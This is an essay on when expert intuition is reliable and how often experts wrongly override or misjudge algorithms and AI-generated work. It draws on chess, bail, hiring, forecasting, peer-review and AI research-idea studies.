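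Even so, a player's first idea is sometimes good. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) reports that weaker players had more trouble with short-term tactics than with long-term strategy, especially when they had to choose quickly. When Raab and colleagues repeated the experiment, the lower-rated players' first ideas were not clearly better than their later ones.

Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, studied stronger players: 20 grandmasters who had played both standard games (about three minutes per move) and blitz games (about seven and a half seconds per move) in tournaments at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands in 1998 and 1999. Vidulich and Tsang matched 104 pairs of games so that each player met the same opponents at both speeds. A chess program measured, in pawns, how much worse each move was than the best one available.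 The average loss per move rose from 0.20 in standard games to 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players played worse in blitz. Mistakes were more frequent in blitz (27% of moves instead of 20%) and about half a pawn bigger.

They also revisit the evidence that grandmasters need little time. Simon and Gobet had argued that Garry Kasparov played only slightly worse against several masters at once than in ordinary games. His performance fell from an Elo rating of 2750 to 2646, which other researchers estimated would have moved him from first in the world to about sixtieth. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 104 points below an opponent should score about 35% against them. Klein and two colleagues studied three masters and three weaker players, and found that only the weaker players played worse in blitz. But their expert's ratings of the moves did not distinguish the two groups even in slow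 games, so the ratings may have been too crude to detect a decline.

These results are compatible with those of Chassy and his co-authors, who also accept that search matters in chess. They gave players of different strengths five seconds and found that the best players saw the most. Vidulich and Tsang varied how much time the same players had and found that even the best did worse when rushed. A grandmaster's first impression can be far better than an amateur's and still be much worse than the judgment the grandmaster could reach in three minutes. Likewise, the bracket engineer may have better intuition than any colleague and still need an hour with an unfamiliar part.

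World champions seem to know fairly well when they can play quickly. In a second study, Vidulich and Tsang analysed eleven world championship matches between seven players, and counted a move as fast if it took less than a minute. From move 21 to move 45, fast moves generally lost less than slow ones, presumably because the players saved their time for difficult positions. But fast moves became much worse from move 36 to move 40, when the players had to hurry to meet a deadline. Fast moves included the fewest mistakes overall, but those mistakes tended to be big. Players can also think during their opponents' turns, so some apparently instant moves may have followed several minutes of analysis.

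### What confidence follows

The champions' choice of when to move quickly is a sort of confidence, and it was mostly well placed. But confidence can also grow without skill in several ways.

Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth described one of them in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), a theoretical analysis of what they called the persistence of the illusion of validity. Like the personnel manager with her test, people usually see outcomes only for the cases they accepted. Suppose 80 of every 100 designs would hold. An engineer who approves 50 of them by tossing a coin will see about 40 succeed, and may take the 80% success rate as proof of her judgment. About 40 of the 50 she turned down would have held as well, but nobody built them. Her confidence can grow this way for decades without her accuracy improving.

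The psychologist Asher Koriat studied confidence using general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. On most questions, people who chose the right answer were more confident than people who chose the wrong one. But some questions, such as whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, lead most people to the wrong answer, and on those questions the people who got it wrong were more confident. In a 2008 article, Koriat concluded that people are more confident when they choose the common answer, whether or not it is correct. His explanation is that people draw on a shared stock of associations and feel sure when most of what comes to mind supports the same answer.

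Suppose a bone-like bracket is sound but eight out of ten engineers reject it. If Koriat's finding carries over to them, the eight will on average be more confident than the two who accept it. Koriat showed in 2012 that taking the answer of the more confident of two people improves accuracy on questions that most people get right, but reduces it on questions that most people get wrong. A manager who always backs the most confident engineer may therefore do well on ordinary brackets and badly on this one.

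The manager can't tell from the confidence alone which kind of bracket it is. But Koriat's volunteers weren't experts, and most questions aren't deceptive, so researchers have to look for the ones that are. His results are a good reason to expect confidence to mislead when a whole profession shares a mistaken habit, but they don't show that engineers share such a habit about bone-like parts.

Confidence can also become more accurate with practice. In the 1991 experiment with W and Q, players guessed after each set of trials how they ranked against other students. After the first thirty trials, these guesses barely correlated with the points the players had earned (0.10). After another thirty, the correlation was 0.42. Weather forecasters are a much stronger example.

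People who have had little chance to check their judgments do less well. The British Psychological Society describes experiments by Leach and Weick in which volunteers studied strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judged by gut feeling whether new strings followed them too. Another study, with 222 people, used sequences of pictures. People's general faith in their intuition didn't reflect how well they did. Their confidence in these particular judgments also showed no sizeable relation to their accuracy, although the data were too weak to rule one out.

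### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave an expert a correct solution from a source that works differently from a human. Computers graded the chess moves, but the positions came from games between people. People also made the handbags, including the fakes. The random boards had no human author, but they weren't solutions, so experts had no correct solution to wrongly reject.

Chess would be a good place to run the missing experiment. Researchers could collect moves that a program plays and that strong players find absurd, some winning and some losing. They would show these to grandmasters without saying which ones win, ask for an immediate verdict and a confidence rating, and ask for a second verdict after ten minutes of analysis. The immediate verdicts would give the likelihood ratio of an expert's instant dislike, and the second verdicts would show how much of the error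 grandmasters can correct with more time. Researchers have already taught grandmasters ideas from the chess program AlphaZero, but they were testing whether people could learn the ideas, not how often grandmasters would wrongly reject them.

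## Records of experts overriding algorithms

The missing chess experiment would show how often experts wrongly reject a machine's answers. Some courts, shops and employers already have rougher evidence of this, because they give staff an algorithm's recommendation and let them override it. These overrides happen in real work, and researchers can sometimes find out afterwards whether the override was correct. The algorithms mostly date from before 2020 and predict things like sales or people's behaviour, so none of them produced a novel design like a bone-shaped bracket.

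### The outcome nobody sees

If a judge jails a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. Likewise, the bracket engineer doesn't learn how the parts she rejects would have performed. Researchers can't solve this problem by looking only at the defendants who were released. If judges have any skill, then among the defendants the algorithm rates as low-risk, the ones they release are safer than the ones they jail, so leaving out the jailed defendants makes the algorithm look better than it is.

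Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, show how much the missing outcomes can matter. In their study of bail decisions in a large American city, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the researchers assumed that all the jailed defendants would have behaved well or that all would have behaved badly. The reliability of a study of overrides therefore depends on how it estimates the missing outcomes.

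### Managers who overrode a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had adopted an online test for applicants to routine service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm rated each applicant green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (lowest). Hiring managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they chose. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 of roughly 400,000 applicants.

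Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a worse colour while someone with a better one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. The study judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. This mattered to the firms because they paid for weeks of training, and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days.

The managers who made the most exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation above the average was associated with stays about 6% shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions because they noticed something promising in an applicant, those who made the most should have had workers who stayed longer.

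Comparing managers instead of applicants avoids the problem of missing outcomes. But nobody assigned managers to applicants at random, so Hoffman and colleagues also looked for some of the missing outcomes. Some applicants whom a manager had passed over were hired at the same place in a later month. The passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference too small to be sure of. The evidence was clearer for reds hired as exceptions. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than these reds, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer.

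Hoffman and colleagues' data don't include job offers, which is a real weakness because if every green applicant turns a job down and the manager then hires a yellow, the hire is recorded as an exception even though she never chose to make one. The result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely to happen. The managers might also have been looking for fast workers rather than ones who would stay, but in the six firms that measured output, exceptions weren't associated with higher productivity.

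### Bail judges

The bail study handles the problem of missing outcomes better. It covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm added up points for factors such as a defendant's age at first arrest and number of past convictions, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. The law allowed them to consider only whether the defendant was likely to miss court or be arrested again, which provides a fairly clear standard for judging their decisions.

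Cases were assigned to judges by shift, so different judges saw much the same mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone, and their cases show roughly how the whole group behaves when free, including defendants a stricter judge would have jailed. Angelova and colleagues used the pattern across judges to estimate that the misconduct rate would be 14.7% if a judge released everyone. They repeated the estimate for defendants below various risk scores, which let them compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Matching the release rates matters because a lenient judge will tend to see more misconduct than a strict one, even if both are equally good at predicting it.

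The judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have had less misconduct if they had flipped a coin.

That last group is good news for experts, but it would be hard to pick out in advance. Its members had about as many years of experience as the other judges, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The one notable difference in background was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. The estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise to show reliably who was good.

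The better and worse judges seem to have differed in how they used private information, meaning facts that the judge had and the algorithm didn't use. The report on each defendant contained much of this information, such as where he lived and whether a court officer had noted signs of mental illness. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the worse judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will misbehave.

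The worse judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to jail people the algorithm rated low risk, with no detectable improvement in their results. Angelova and colleagues call their evidence about the judges' reasoning suggestive, but it is consistent with one-sided feedback. A judge may well hear about a release that ended in violence, but she can't find out that a defendant she jailed would have behaved perfectly. Over the years, this might make her more cautious without making her better at judging which defendants are dangerous.

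An override doesn't always reflect what the expert predicts, however. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of certain decisions for the judge, perhaps because the judge can point to it if things go wrong. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Some overrides therefore depend on who will be blamed, and a judge can follow an algorithm despite believing it is wrong.

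### A randomised test with merchants

A company can avoid much of this difficulty by trying both decisions. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes a car parts retailer that did so. Its merchants could overrule software that flagged products for removal from stores. For each of about 4,400 products, the company followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. Researchers could therefore see what happened under both decisions for the same product.

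The merchants' overrides lowered profitability by 5.77% on average. Merchants did worse than the software on older products, whose sales were steady or falling, but better on newer products, whose sales were still growing. One plausible reason is that the software relies on past data, which is scarce for a fairly new product, while a merchant may know why customers have started asking for it.

So people can have their greatest advantage over an algorithm when something is new. This is consistent with the argument that experts misjudge novel AI solutions, because a parts merchant has usually watched many similar car parts catch on or fail, while the software lacked relevant data.

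### Adjusted sales forecasts

Demand forecasts are even easier to check, because researchers can compare actual sales with both the software's forecast and the version a person adjusted. For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Staff changed an average of 75% of forecasts across the companies, and 91% at the food company.

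Outside the retailer, the changes helped a little, reducing the average error (as a percentage of actual sales) by 3.6 percentage points. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Downward changes helped much more than upward ones, more than a third of which went in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6 if the forecasters had been allowed to adjust only downwards.

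They blame optimism for the bad upward changes, since forecasters picked up their colleagues' enthusiasm for the next sales promotion. A forecaster who makes a large change and gets it wrong may have to explain herself to senior managers, so she usually makes one only when she knows something definite. Forecasters often seemed to make small changes to show that they were still doing their jobs. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) describes the same pattern in the full analysis of these data.

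The size of an expert's change to an algorithm's output is a little like confidence, which is usually a poor guide to accuracy. Size was a better guide here, probably because experts faced consequences when they made large changes that turned out to be wrong. An engineer who can reject a strange bracket without consequences has less reason to save her strong objections for cases where she has strong grounds.

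At the retailer, upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But Fildes and Goodwin found that many of the staff's figures were estimates of how much stock would cover nearly any level of demand, which is naturally higher than the most likely level of sales. One has to know what a person was trying to achieve before counting an override as a mistake. Similarly, an engineer might reject a strong enough bracket because she thinks nobody could inspect it for cracks.

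None of the four companies kept an effective record of why people had changed the forecasts. Forecasters could see that a forecast had missed but had no good way to learn which of their reasons tended to be sound. Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording a reason for every change and reviewing the large errors. That seems sensible, though they didn't test whether it improves later overrides.

### When the person could see the mistake

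People do better when the algorithm has made an error they can see. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) studied workers who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. A tool gave them a risk score for each call, but some scores were wrong because the system had miscalculated its inputs. The workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores, and their freedom to disagree reduced the harm from these errors.

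While the tool was miscalculating a family's history with the child welfare service, the workers could still look up the correct history. They had to notice that a score didn't fit the facts, which doesn't require being better than a working algorithm at predicting abuse. The calls were also real, and De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that people might behave differently with invented calls in a laboratory.

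Some algorithmic errors are so obvious that almost anyone would be right to override them. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention software that priced a textbook at $23 million, and another failure that put thousands of products on sale for a penny and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. An expert who rejects a solution because it breaks a hard constraint is making a similar override, but fewer people can see the constraint.

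The evidence from medicine is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues of doctors who departed from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat. Differences between patients that the researchers could measure didn't justify most of the departures, and many doctors did no better than chance. But Finkelstein and colleagues found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more. The guidelines in both studies are written rules for typical patients, so a doctor is more likely to know something relevant that the guidelines leave out than something missed by a program that had read the whole medical record.

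### How a useful doubt can make a bad override

A person's overrides can lower accuracy even if her doubts are informative. Suppose an algorithm is right in 80 of every 100 cases, and a manager overrides half of its 20 wrong answers and a quarter of its 80 right ones. She is twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one (a likelihood ratio of 2), so her rejection is evidence against the answer. But she corrects 10 answers and spoils 20, and accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. With an algorithm this good, her likelihood ratio would have to be above 4 for overriding it on her word alone to raise accuracy.

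The studies of hiring and retail therefore show that firms did worse by acting on their managers' doubts. They don't show that the doubts were worthless, and the managers might have helped if the firm had treated an objection as a reason to look again. The bail results are worse, since most of those judges would have done better by deciding at random.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment from which both rates can be calculated. The researchers asked 26 people to think aloud while deciding whether to accept an AI's predictions. Half of them guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on facts such as age, job and hours worked. They first judged 16 people without help, and later judged the same 16 with the AI's prediction and an explanation of it. The researchers picked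 the cases so that the AI was right about 10 and wrong about 6.

For half the cases, the explanation was a chart showing how much weight the AI had given to each fact. For the other half, it was the two most similar people in the AI's training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The table gives rates calculated from the published counts. For answers participants gave before seeing the AI's prediction, "rejected" means only that their answer differed from it.

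| | Rejected when the AI was wrong | Rejected when the AI was right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer, before seeing the AI's | 41% (32 of 78) | 27% (35 of 130) | 1.5 |
| After seeing the AI's weights | 18% (7 of 39) | 14% (9 of 65) | 1.3 |
| After seeing two similar cases | 38% (15 of 39) | 9% (6 of 65) | 4.2 |

When participants saw the weights, they made 7 good overrides and 9 bad ones, and were slightly less accurate than the AI alone (61% against 62.5%). When they saw similar cases, they made 15 good overrides and 6 bad ones, and were 71% accurate. The explanation changed which predictions they rejected, not how well they could judge incomes.

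Chen and colleagues identified three ways intuition led people to override the AI. Some had a strong feeling about the answer, like the participant who knew something about truck drivers' pay and decided to ignore the prediction. Others disagreed with the importance the AI gave to some fact. The third way was to notice signs that the AI was unreliable in this sort of case, which seems to account for most of the difference in the table. In 13 of the cases with examples, participants could see that the AI had been wrong about both of the similar people, and they overrode it 11 times. The AI's prediction was also wrong in all 13 cases. In the remaining cases with examples, their likelihood ratio was only about 1.7.

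These numbers are small, and Chen and colleagues call their statistical analysis exploratory. The participants were mostly software engineers and researchers, not experts on income, and the AI was a random forest, a far simpler model than a modern chatbot. Professionals may also rely more on what they know. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which experienced child welfare workers did more of their own checking than newer ones, who stayed closer to the algorithm's score.

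Still, the result suggests that seeing where an AI has failed before may help experts. The bracket engineer might find the test results of the two most similar parts more useful than a chart of what the software was optimising. This would work only if somebody had already built and tested parts like the new one.

### From predictions to inventions

The people in these records were mostly judging familiar things. A bail judge has seen many defendants and a hiring manager many applicants, so novelty can't explain their poor results. Their problems also involved many weak cues and a lot of chance in the outcome, and simple formulas have usually beaten clinicians on problems of that kind. The strength of a bracket is much more predictable than a stranger's behaviour over the next few months. An engineer may therefore be much better at assessing brackets than a bail judge is at assessing defendants,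 and it would be a mistake to assume that 90% of engineers would do worse than their software.

The engineer also has a disadvantage the judges didn't have, because her experience is with a different kind of part. More may also be lost when she is wrong. A manager who passes over a green applicant hires someone else, who will probably be nearly as good. If the engineer rejects a design that no person would have thought of, the team may have no other as light or as stiff.

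Private information probably matters as much in judging brackets as in bail decisions. An engineer who knows that a part will sit next to a heater, and that the software didn't simulate heat, has a good reason to override the design. If she has noticed only that the part looks like a bone, the software already had the shape, and she has added only her reaction, which may be no more informative than an out-of-state address. When she can't explain her objection, her colleagues could at least ask what she knows about the part that wasn't in the simulation.

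Testing a rejected bracket is also much easier than finding out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. An engineering team could choose some of the rejected designs at random, as the car-parts retailer did, and build and test them, without needing 62 judges and a statistical extrapolation. The random choice matters because engineers would otherwise tend to pick the designs they already had doubts about rejecting.

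## Tests of experts on new and AI-made work with known outcomes

Overrides mostly involve familiar work. A few research teams have come closer to the engineer's situation by giving experts new or AI-generated ideas, and some also learned how the ideas turned out. The earliest of these studies don't involve AI, because scientists have always had to judge each other's unfamiliar ideas.

### Novel research by other scientists

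Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, turned a grant competition at an American medical school into an experiment. Scientists submitted 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. The organisers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, who scored them from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Applicants and evaluators did not know each other's names. A librarian tagged the proposals with the standard subject terms for medical papers. Boudreau and colleagues treated a proposal as more novel if more of its pairs of terms had never appeared together in the literature.

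The most novel fifth of the proposals got lower scores than expected from their topics and their authors' records. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty went with higher scores. Evaluators who had published on the disease gave scores about 0.4 points lower than those who hadn't, and Boudreau and colleagues think these evaluators noticed more flaws. But the penalty for novelty was no larger among evaluators whose work was close to the proposal. This counts somewhat against the idea that the penalty comes from deep experience in a particular subject, although all the evaluators were accomplished medical researchers.

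Nobody knows which of these proposals would have succeeded. Boudreau and colleagues concede that very novel proposals might be worse on average, in which case the evaluators were right to mark them down. So the study shows that experts penalise novelty, but not how often they reject good ideas for being novel.

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, found no such penalty in about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They measured a paper's novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in its reference list were. The journals accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth; the average acceptance rate was 32%. Most of this preference came from editors. The outside reviewers, who know the subject best, neither favoured nor punished novelty overall. Papers did best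 if they combined a few unusual references with a mostly conventional list.

One explanation for the different results is that one group of experts judged grant proposals, which describe untried ideas, while the other judged manuscripts, which report findings. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which even unbiased experts mark down surprising proposals, because a surprising idea is by definition one they have reason to doubt, and its author has no findings yet to persuade them. Once there are findings, the same surprise makes the paper more valuable. If this explanation is right, an engineer should be more open to a strange bracket that comes with a stress analysis than to one that comes only as a drawing.

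The studies also measured novelty differently, and an unusual reference list may not strike a reviewer as strange. Missing data could matter too. Teplitskiy and colleagues could include a rejected paper only if it was published elsewhere and they could trace it, which excluded about half of the papers rejected by the biology journal *Cell*. Their data therefore omit any paper so odd that nobody would publish it.

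### What happened to rejected papers

*The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication* followed 1,021 manuscripts that a leading chemistry journal had rejected and found that other journals later published 94% of them. Because most rejected papers are eventually published, researchers can compare their citation counts with those of accepted papers.

*Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* compared the papers that a journal on social simulation rejected with those it accepted. The rejected papers that were published elsewhere averaged about 14 citations, while the accepted papers averaged 34, so the editors were mostly rejecting papers that would have less influence. But 57% of the rejected papers that got published went to journals with a higher impact factor (a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited), and 38% of those received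 more citations than the first journal's average article of that year. By this measure, a fair number of the rejections look mistaken.

The measure is rough. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* points out that rejected papers come out later, may have improved in response to reviewers' comments, and gain or lose citations because of the journal that publishes them. Citations also measure a paper's influence, not whether it was right. Teplitskiy and colleagues recall that *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, a fundamental force, as "too removed from reality". That was clearly a mistake, but one case can't show how often journals make such mistakes.

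### Choosing the better of two ideas

In a cleaner test, experts predict a result that somebody has already measured. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Each researcher read descriptions of pairs of methods, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its own rules, and predicted which had done better on a set of tests. Both methods in a pair came from a published paper that had compared them. Five researchers judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it.

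The majority of the five was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than a coin toss. A language model that Wen and colleagues had trained for the task was right on 29 (64.4%). In a forced choice like this, the likelihood ratio of a rejection is the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. For these majorities the ratio is about 1, so their rejection of a method was no evidence against it.

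Given the sampling error with only 45 pairs, the majorities' real accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The pairs may also have been unusually hard. Wen and colleagues call them a challenging subset in one place and a sample from the full test in another, but their model did much better on the full test (77%) than on these pairs.

After seeing the answers, Wen and colleagues also picked the most accurate researcher on each topic, and together these five got 60%. But if five people on each topic had guessed at random on nine pairs, the best guesser would have scored nearly 70% on average, so the 60% doesn't show that anyone had skill.

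Individual researchers agreed with their majority 75.1% of the time. Wen and colleagues compare this with a similar rate among reviewers for a large AI conference, but some of the agreement is automatic because each person's vote counts toward the majority. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time, so the researchers agreed only slightly more than coin tossers would. If they had shared a strong misleading habit, they would have agreed much more often and done worse than chance. They apparently had few useful cues, rather than all following the same bad one.

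The underlying model, GPT-4.1, scored about 52% on the full test at first and reached 77% only after training on 6,000 older pairs labeled with the right answers. This suggests that the environment was fairly regular, but that learning it took thousands of examples with clear feedback. A researcher with nineteen papers, the average in this group, has seen the outcomes of far fewer ideas. Kahneman and Klein would probably say that the cues were valid but the experts lacked the practice to learn them.

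Training the model to write out its reasoning before answering removed the gain and left it at about 48%. *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas*, a later study, reports better results with reasoning. It used 11,488 pairs and a fairly small model, which reached 77.1% after training, and 71.35% when it also had to explain its answers. GPT-5 got 61.1% without special training, so general-purpose models may no longer be at chance on this sort of task. These figures can't be compared with the 48.9% that Wen and colleagues' experts scored, because the pairs were different.

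### Predicting the results of neuroscience experiments

Experts have done better at predicting ordinary results in their own field. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from recent abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each question pairs a real abstract with a copy altered to give a different but plausible result, and the person has to pick the real one.

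The 171 neuroscientists correctly rejected the false version 63.4% of the time and wrongly rejected the true one 36.6% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. Even on the questions where they rated their own expertise highest, their accuracy rose only to 66.2%. According to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*, the participants had ten years' experience on average and answered nine questions each.

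The language models, which were small or old even by the standards of 2024, averaged 81.4%. Luo and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to each version of the abstract and counted the more probable version as its choice. The models did much worse when they had only the sentences with the changed result, so they were evidently using the description of the methods as well. The researchers also looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none.

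Both neuroscientists and models were right more often on this test when they were more confident. This fits Koriat's finding that confidence follows the common answer, because most people on the test usually chose correctly. The result is a good reason to listen to a confident neuroscientist about an ordinary experiment.

BrainBench is mostly a test of ordinary findings. The lead author told The Decoder that the models' success suggests "a great deal of science is not truly novel". *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reported that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also excelled at BrainBench, and these models almost certainly did not read abstracts as a scientist does. Neuroscientists and models also mostly found different questions hard (the correlation in difficulty was 0.15, against 0.75 between models), so an expert may still notice something that several models all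 miss.

### When experts overrated an AI's ideas

People produced the work in both of these tests. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) instead studied research ideas from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. In an earlier study, reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from had scored the AI's ideas higher than those of human experts. Si and colleagues wanted to see whether the AI's ideas would live up to their scores.

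They recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each of them an idea to carry out, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper about the result. They could change details of the experiment but not the central method. Another set of reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

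| | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ideas on every measure. Afterwards the AI's ideas were slightly behind, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The larger fall is more certain, and it means reviewers had overrated the AI's ideas on paper.

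This is the opposite of the mistake the engineer might make with a bone-like bracket. If experts mainly marked AI work down for looking strange, the AI's ideas should have scored low at first and higher once somebody tried them. These ideas were all for new ways of prompting a language model, and probably looked quite normal to the people who judged them.

Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that it was hard to tell whether they would. Nearly every reviewer who saw the results considered them, and many also noticed missing comparisons or high costs that the first reviewers had overlooked. In most cases, scores from before and after the experiments were only weakly related. Among the AI's ideas, those rated most exciting beforehand tended to be rated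 somewhat less exciting afterwards.

The outcome in this study is still an expert's opinion, although a better informed one, and the results may not apply to newer models or other kinds of research. Wen and colleagues tested their trained model on 35 ideas from this project, including some by the AI, and it picked the better one 63.6% of the time. This suggests that the descriptions contained information that could have helped the reviewers.

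### Fluent writing and other signs of effort

Kusumegi and colleagues' study of preprints suggests that polished prose is now a much weaker sign of careful work. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, warn that fluent AI text raises an idea's score regardless of how good the idea is. They recommend putting all ideas into a common format before scoring and not telling evaluators who wrote each one.

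Si and colleagues' results don't isolate the effect of prose on the AI ideas' inflated scores, but they do contain an example of a related cue. The AI often proposed recruiting experts or native speakers to check a model's answers, and one reviewer thought such a study could be a major contribution. The researchers who carried out the ideas replaced these studies with cheaper automatic checks. A person who proposes such a study presumably expects to have to organise it, so the proposal is some evidence that she is serious, whereas an AI can propose one without expecting to organise it. This can't be the main explanation for the inflated scores, because it affected only 6 of the 24 AI ideas, and the AI ideas' scores still fell further than the human ideas' did when Si and colleagues left those six out.

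Wen and colleagues found that mathematics could also mislead experts. They selected pairs of ideas in which the more mathematically complex one had lost, and the human judges often preferred it anyway. However, anyone who used complexity as a cue was bound to do badly on pairs selected this way, even if complexity is a sensible cue in general.

Overrating AI work reduces the value of an expert's approval more than that of her rejection. Suppose Ruth rejects 90% of wrong solutions and 10% of correct ones, then becomes half as likely to reject any solution because everything she reads is so well written. She now rejects 45% of wrong solutions and 5% of correct ones, so she is still 9 times as likely to reject a wrong solution as a correct one. But she accepts 95% of correct solutions and 55% of wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio for her approval has fallen from 9 to about 1.7. If fluent writing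 affects experts this way, their objections to well-written AI proposals should be taken as seriously as before, but their endorsements should count for much less.

Familiarity may also lead experts to rate AI ideas more highly. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the research questions in the scientists' own papers. The 6,749 who responded thought hypotheses that resembled their own were less novel but more likely to be true, and were more willing to adopt them.

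This might be a prejudice against unfamiliar ideas, or it might be a reasonable judgment. The scientists had already written papers about these questions, so many of them would have had evidence for their own hypothesis and could reasonably think that similar ones were probably true. Nobody tested the AI's hypotheses, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

Bao and colleagues also found that more senior scientists were less willing to adopt the AI's ideas, but didn't rate their quality any lower. Likewise, a senior engineer who says she wouldn't use a bracket may still believe it would hold, so it would help to ask her about both.

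### Teaching grandmasters a program's ideas

If experts reject a strange solution because they have never seen anything like it, showing them more examples could help. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned entirely by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its ideas are therefore a good example of solutions from outside an expert's experience.

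Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for concepts, meaning patterns that went with a particular plan. They kept a concept only if it contained something missing from human games and another AI could learn it from examples. Then they turned the concepts into chess puzzles for four top grandmasters, including former world champions. The players tried to find the right moves, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried again.

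In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and keep attacking on the side of the board where they are already strong. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side. According to the program's analysis, this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

After seeing AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters found more of the moves it would have chosen. Their comments showed they understood and appreciated its plans. Schut and colleagues say that many of the concepts combined familiar chess ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. They suggest that people learn early which ideas matter in which kind of position, and that AlphaZero didn't acquire those habits.

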